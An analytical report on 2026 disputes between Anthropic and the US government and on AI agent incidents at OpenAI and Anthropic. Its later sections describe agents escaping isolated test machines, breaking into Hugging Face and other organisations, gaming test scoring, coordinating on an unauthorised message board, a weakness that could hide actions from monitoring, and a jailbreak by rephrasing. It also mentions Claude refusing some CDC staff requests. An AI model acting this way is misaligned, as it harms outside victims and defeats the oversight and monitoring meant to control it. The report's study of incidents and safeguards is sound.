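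The threat of losing the Pentagon's cloud contract would have been weak on its own. Split equally, $9 billion over about five and a half years is roughly $0.4 billion a year for each company, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Google under the contract that began in April average about $16 billion a year. But the military buys other things from these companies, and an administration can also hurt them through antitrust cases and export licences.

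### How Amazon, Google and Microsoft responded

All three told reporters in the first week of March that Claude would remain available to their customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that the designation allowed it to keep working with Anthropic outside defence. On 10 March, Microsoft also filed a brief in the California court asking the judge to block the designation temporarily.

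Trade associations whose members include the three companies also filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed one too, on their own behalf.

Google and Amazon then did more business with Anthropic. Their current contracts began in April and May, while one of the two designations was still in force. A judge had already blocked Hegseth's broader ban, 27 days after he announced it, so neither company had to risk its military business to sign. Nobody knows whether they would have signed if the ban had lasted a year.

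Smaller companies were more nervous. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to the military. Some of these companies went further than the rules required because they feared losing a much larger relationship, as did the payment processors that dropped games Mastercard says it never asked about.

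### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under FASCSA go directly to that court. On 26 March, Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation.

The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court accepted Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But the court considered one company's financial losses less serious than judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

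Lin made her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on most points:

- The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment.
- It had given Anthropic no warning and no chance to respond, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
- Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur.

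Lin also thought the security rationale was a pretext. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. According to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

Lin relied partly on a 2024 Supreme Court case, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, about a New York official accused of pressing insurers to drop the NRA. The appeals court had applied a similar principle when it ruled against Sheriff Dart for pressing Visa and Mastercard over Backpage. That principle limits officials' ability to punish a lab's speech through its cloud provider, but it protects the lab much less if they have a lawful reason unrelated to speech.

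On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that Anthropic's motive did not matter. He also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

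Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, also criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying it creates uncertainty for contractors.

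Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, while Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider measures. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to continue treating the FASCSA order as binding.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C.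 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should decide how the military uses Claude

The government argues that elected officials and the commanders they appoint should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

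The Pentagon had some reasons to worry about this. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic offered exceptions to its restrictions, but only if officials called the company in real time. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Claude had refused some staff requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage".

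Anthropic had answers to each of these. Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to the operation. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model running on Pentagon systems. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before the Pentagon approves it.

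The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could supply new versions. Lin replied to that argument that many defence software suppliers could tamper with an update if they wanted to, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

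The Pentagon has a strong case for ending the contract. Even Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Its case for punishing Anthropic's other business is much weaker, because Hegseth had no legal authority for the broadest measure and the government's lawyers stopped defending it.

### The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

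On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was disabling its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. It disabled them for Americans too. Anthropic does not normally check its users' citizenship, so it probably had no quick way to exclude only foreigners.

The government acted on national security grounds because it feared that the models could help hackers. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, relays media reports that the warning came from Amazon. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and found that rephrasing a question could get it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities. They took this finding to the White House, and the restrictions followed. Some reports say that Amazon told Anthropic first.

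Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would give the same information without any trick. On 14 June dozens of security executives signed a letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. They described the capability as a normal feature of any model that can write secure code.

Chris Wysopal, a signatory and co-founder of the software security company Veracode, made three further objections. He argued that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own code, so withdrawing them hurts defenders as well as attackers. He also said that no useful model will ever be completely immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards, and that the usual remedy is to report the problem to the developer so it can fix it. Finally, he complained that the government had not been open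 about how it decided which models were dangerous.

The best argument for the order is that it was fast and reversible. If foreign hackers could use Fable 5 to find serious flaws in American software, the government could not undo the damage even after a fix, whereas Anthropic could turn the models back on. That argument depends on Fable 5 being more dangerous than the models that stayed online, which Anthropic and the security executives disputed.

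The feud over military contracts also made the government's motives harder to trust. On 14 June Hegseth wrote that every day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The next day his department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models.

The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored both models. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, had told Roytburg that the two sides would soon make up and then fall out again within weeks. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

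The Commerce Department had evidently found a way to restrict foreigners' use of a model running in an American data centre. It had no such clear power over the chips, because it did not treat renting them over the internet as an export and the Senate had not passed the bill to change that.

### Amazon as an informant

If the reports are right, Amazon, a compute supplier, helped change what Anthropic released. Amazon acted as what Kraakman called a whistleblower, and Anthropic withdrew two models within days.

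But Amazon did not use its position as Anthropic's compute supplier. Its researchers questioned a model that was already on sale, as any customer or rival could have done. They could have made the same discovery if Anthropic had run Fable 5 in its own data centre. There are no reports that Amazon looked at Anthropic's training runs or threatened to cut off its access to chips.

Amazon's motives are as hard to judge as Musk's would be. Roytburg reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, so Amazon had a lot to lose, which makes a sincere warning more believable. But Amazon also develops its own models and sells those of Anthropic's competitors. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, said a setback for the leading lab would not hurt Amazon much because Amazon was behind in the race to build the best models.

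Before acting on such a tip, a government can have its own experts repeat the test and try it on competing models. It is not publicly known whether officials did this before restricting Fable 5.

### Would owning data centres have protected Anthropic?

The two actions put pressure on Anthropic in different ways.

| | Supply-chain designation | Export restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic |
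| What Anthropic lost | Military sales, and some customers who were afraid to stay | All use of its two newest models, temporarily |
| What Anthropic changed | Nothing; it kept both restrictions | It withdrew the models from every customer |
| Role of rented compute | None, except in the ban that Lin blocked | None known |

The designation put pressure on Anthropic mainly through the government's power as a customer. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. It still did not give in, as it had plenty of other buyers and maintained that dropping the restrictions would undermine the purpose for which it was founded. In October, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers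 might delay purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The export restrictions changed Anthropic's conduct far more quickly because they made it illegal for Anthropic to keep serving its foreign users. Owning every chip would not have helped, because the order restricted who could use the models, wherever they ran, and a company with American offices, staff and bank accounts cannot safely ignore it. A lab's own data centre is also easy for officials to find and impossible to move abroad.

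Owning compute would have made a difference only against Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. If the cloud companies had obeyed the ban at once, a lab that rented all its compute would have gone offline, while a lab that owned half could have kept that half running for the 27 days it took to get an injunction. That protection would have weakened over time. Chip makers, builders, power companies and banks also do business with the military, so the ban could have made it hard for the lab to replace broken machines, buy new ones or borrow money.

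Renting gave Anthropic a different kind of protection, because it gave powerful companies a reason to take its side against the government. Microsoft sold Claude and used it in its own products, so it had a commercial reason to oppose the designation, and it could afford the lawyers to do so. Google and Amazon stood to lose a very large customer and part of the value of their shares in Anthropic. A lab that built everything for itself would have had fewer such allies.

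## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who halted the work

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. Both labs were renting much of their compute, and the disclosures gave their suppliers a stronger reason to intervene than at any earlier point.

### What the agents did

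OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on machines it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July.

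The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating, but kept going because they had read that the scoring also checked the method. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't check it, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

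OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

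OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same test, and the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

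Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside company running the tests had mistakenly left internet access open, although the instructions told Claude it had none. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

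### The pauses and who decided them

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Both companies thought flawed training tasks had taught their models to cheat.

| Date in 2026 | Who decided | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | The hacking test, and the service that ran isolated machines for training | The test was still off in late August; some training resumed under tighter controls |
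| 23–29 July | OpenAI | All work with the research model and its close relatives | No general restart announced by late August |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | OpenAI | Work with its next model, Astra, that did not meet new security rules | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
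| After the July disclosure | Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, by outsiders and briefly by its own staff | Both had resumed by 31 August |
| After the July disclosure | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August |
| About 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days, to 1 October |
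| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | The first, most expensive stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks, to January |

The labs made all of these decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pauses to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. In a later post, OpenAI presented the two-week pause as keeping its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not make a system safe enough. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing it that way.

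The August pause was also partial. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its systems and fixed the flaws they found. An Associated Press report, excerpted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026), placed the decision to pause hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing further incidents. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes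 OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which means the pause began around 20 September and the bad publicity probably didn't cause it.

Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

Anthropic had slowed its own work before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on one model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the reassignment alongside the summer pauses,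 but Anthropic says most of those teams had met their security targets by early summer. Amodei said the November delay was not a response to any incident either, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, welcomed the August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* is more sceptical and says AI companies call for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. The table shows that they did stop some work, though mostly for weeks and only until they judged their own fixes good enough.

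### What the compute suppliers did

A limited search, mostly about Microsoft, found no public record of a compute supplier warning, investigating, restricting or suspending either lab over these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention any supplier asking them to pause in their August posts about the pauses. Amazon, Google, Oracle or another supplier may have said something that attracted little attention.

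Microsoft's Satya Nadella came closest on 10 October. He told companies in a post to assume that any model they use is compromised, and to make sure an authorised person can always shut it down mid-task, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. He also wanted independent audits and prompt disclosure of incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella's AI safety plan* (2026). His advice was for businesses that use AI, and neither report mentions a new condition on the compute Microsoft sells to OpenAI or Anthropic.

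Compute suppliers could hardly have spotted the problem before the labs did. Part of OpenAI's research system ran in a public cloud, where agents gained administrator access on 19 July using credentials taken from OpenAI. The cloud company might have seen unusual commands, but they would have come from its customer's own account. Anthropic's suppliers had even less evidence, because Claude acted in the outside tester's environment.

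The most useful evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, which a compute supplier doesn't normally see. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

The underlying cause may be even harder to see from outside. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test machine and attacked other companies' systems. The same model without that training misbehaved less, but a supplier would have seen two similar training runs.

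But once OpenAI had publicly admitted the attack on 21 July, its suppliers no longer had to detect anything. Cloud companies' standard terms typically forbid attacks on other systems, so a supplier had about as good a reason to suspend OpenAI as AWS had to suspend Parler, unless OpenAI had negotiated an exception. There are several reasons why a supplier might still have done nothing in public:

- OpenAI had already stopped the test and was shutting down the research model. A suspension would mainly have hurt its customers, whom the incident had not affected.
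- The supplier may have asked OpenAI for assurances in private. Companies usually keep talks about security incidents confidential, and OpenAI would have had little reason to publicise a warning.
- Suspending one of its largest customers would have cost the supplier a great deal of money.

Money doesn't explain why no supplier publicly demanded better monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it checks, so a lab running agents on 100,000 chips would need about 20,000 more to monitor them. A supplier that insisted on such monitoring could rent out more chips, although in a shortage the lab might have to take them from other work.

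### Victims, employees and officials

Several other groups put pressure on the labs, with very different access and powers.

| Outsider | What they could see | What they could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and other victims | Intrusions into their own systems | Nothing directly, though they could sue or go to the police |
| The press | Leaks, interviews and published reports | Nothing |
| Labs' employees | Whatever their jobs gave them access to | Nothing as critics, though some could stop a test as part of their job |
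| Legislators | What companies and witnesses told them | Documents and testimony, if a committee issued a subpoena |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Company records it demanded | Documents and testimony, and changes in business practices through a court order or settlement |
| METR and Redwood | Records and staff inside OpenAI, within agreed limits | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | How a model behaved in its own tests | Nothing |

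Hugging Face probably had the most influence. It announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three days later, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems, but it established the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI would therefore have taken a big risk by keeping quiet.

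OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, so Hugging Face's disclosure also contributed indirectly to the pauses at Anthropic. Most victims had less influence, and some may not have known who was responsible. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

Employees knew first in May and June, but the warnings didn't lead anyone to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff who respond to its most serious alerts to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Fortune described this as an automatic pause, but in August OpenAI was still building the tools to stop tests without a person's decision.

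Some employees also applied public pressure. Many at Anthropic, including some senior leaders, signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI development. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI left in the months around the incident, though their departures alone don't show that they objected to how OpenAI handled it.

Journalists drew public attention to the failures, but they often relied on what the companies chose to publish. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), for example, is based on OpenAI's technical report. The Wall Street Journal's reporting on GPT-6.1 Astra was an exception.

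Officials had the strongest legal powers, but there is no sign that they ordered any of these pauses. OpenAI had already ended its August pause when Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the company over the break-in. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the incident didn't cause it, though the investigation may have made the labs more careful. On 9 October the Trump administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. By contrast, the export restrictions in June had taken two Anthropic models offline within days.

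### Evaluators inside the labs

METR and Redwood Research saw far more than a supplier could, but OpenAI decided what they would examine. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while the web version of their report lists 26 June as the start. Either way, the period leaves out the warnings in May and OpenAI's response after 19 July, so the investigators could not independently assess whether managers should have stopped the work sooner. They did say that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

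METR wants investigators to have much deeper access after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks they should be able to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's planned fixes would work. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

On 22 October, a later review by METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. These outsiders had no power over OpenAI's chips and made no known threat, but the lab said it had changed its systems because of what they found.

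Anthropic has since committed to letting evaluators work inside the company for longer, and Altman has promised that OpenAI will do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported in September. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal tools. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's version "somewhat embedded", which suggests he thought it fell short of the promise.

These arrangements depend on the labs' consent. An evaluator who finds a problem can tell managers and, if the agreement allows, the public, but can't stop a training run. Amodei proposed on 30 November that federal law should require labs to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and should let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Evaluators could then stay even if a lab wanted them to leave, whether it rented or owned its compute.
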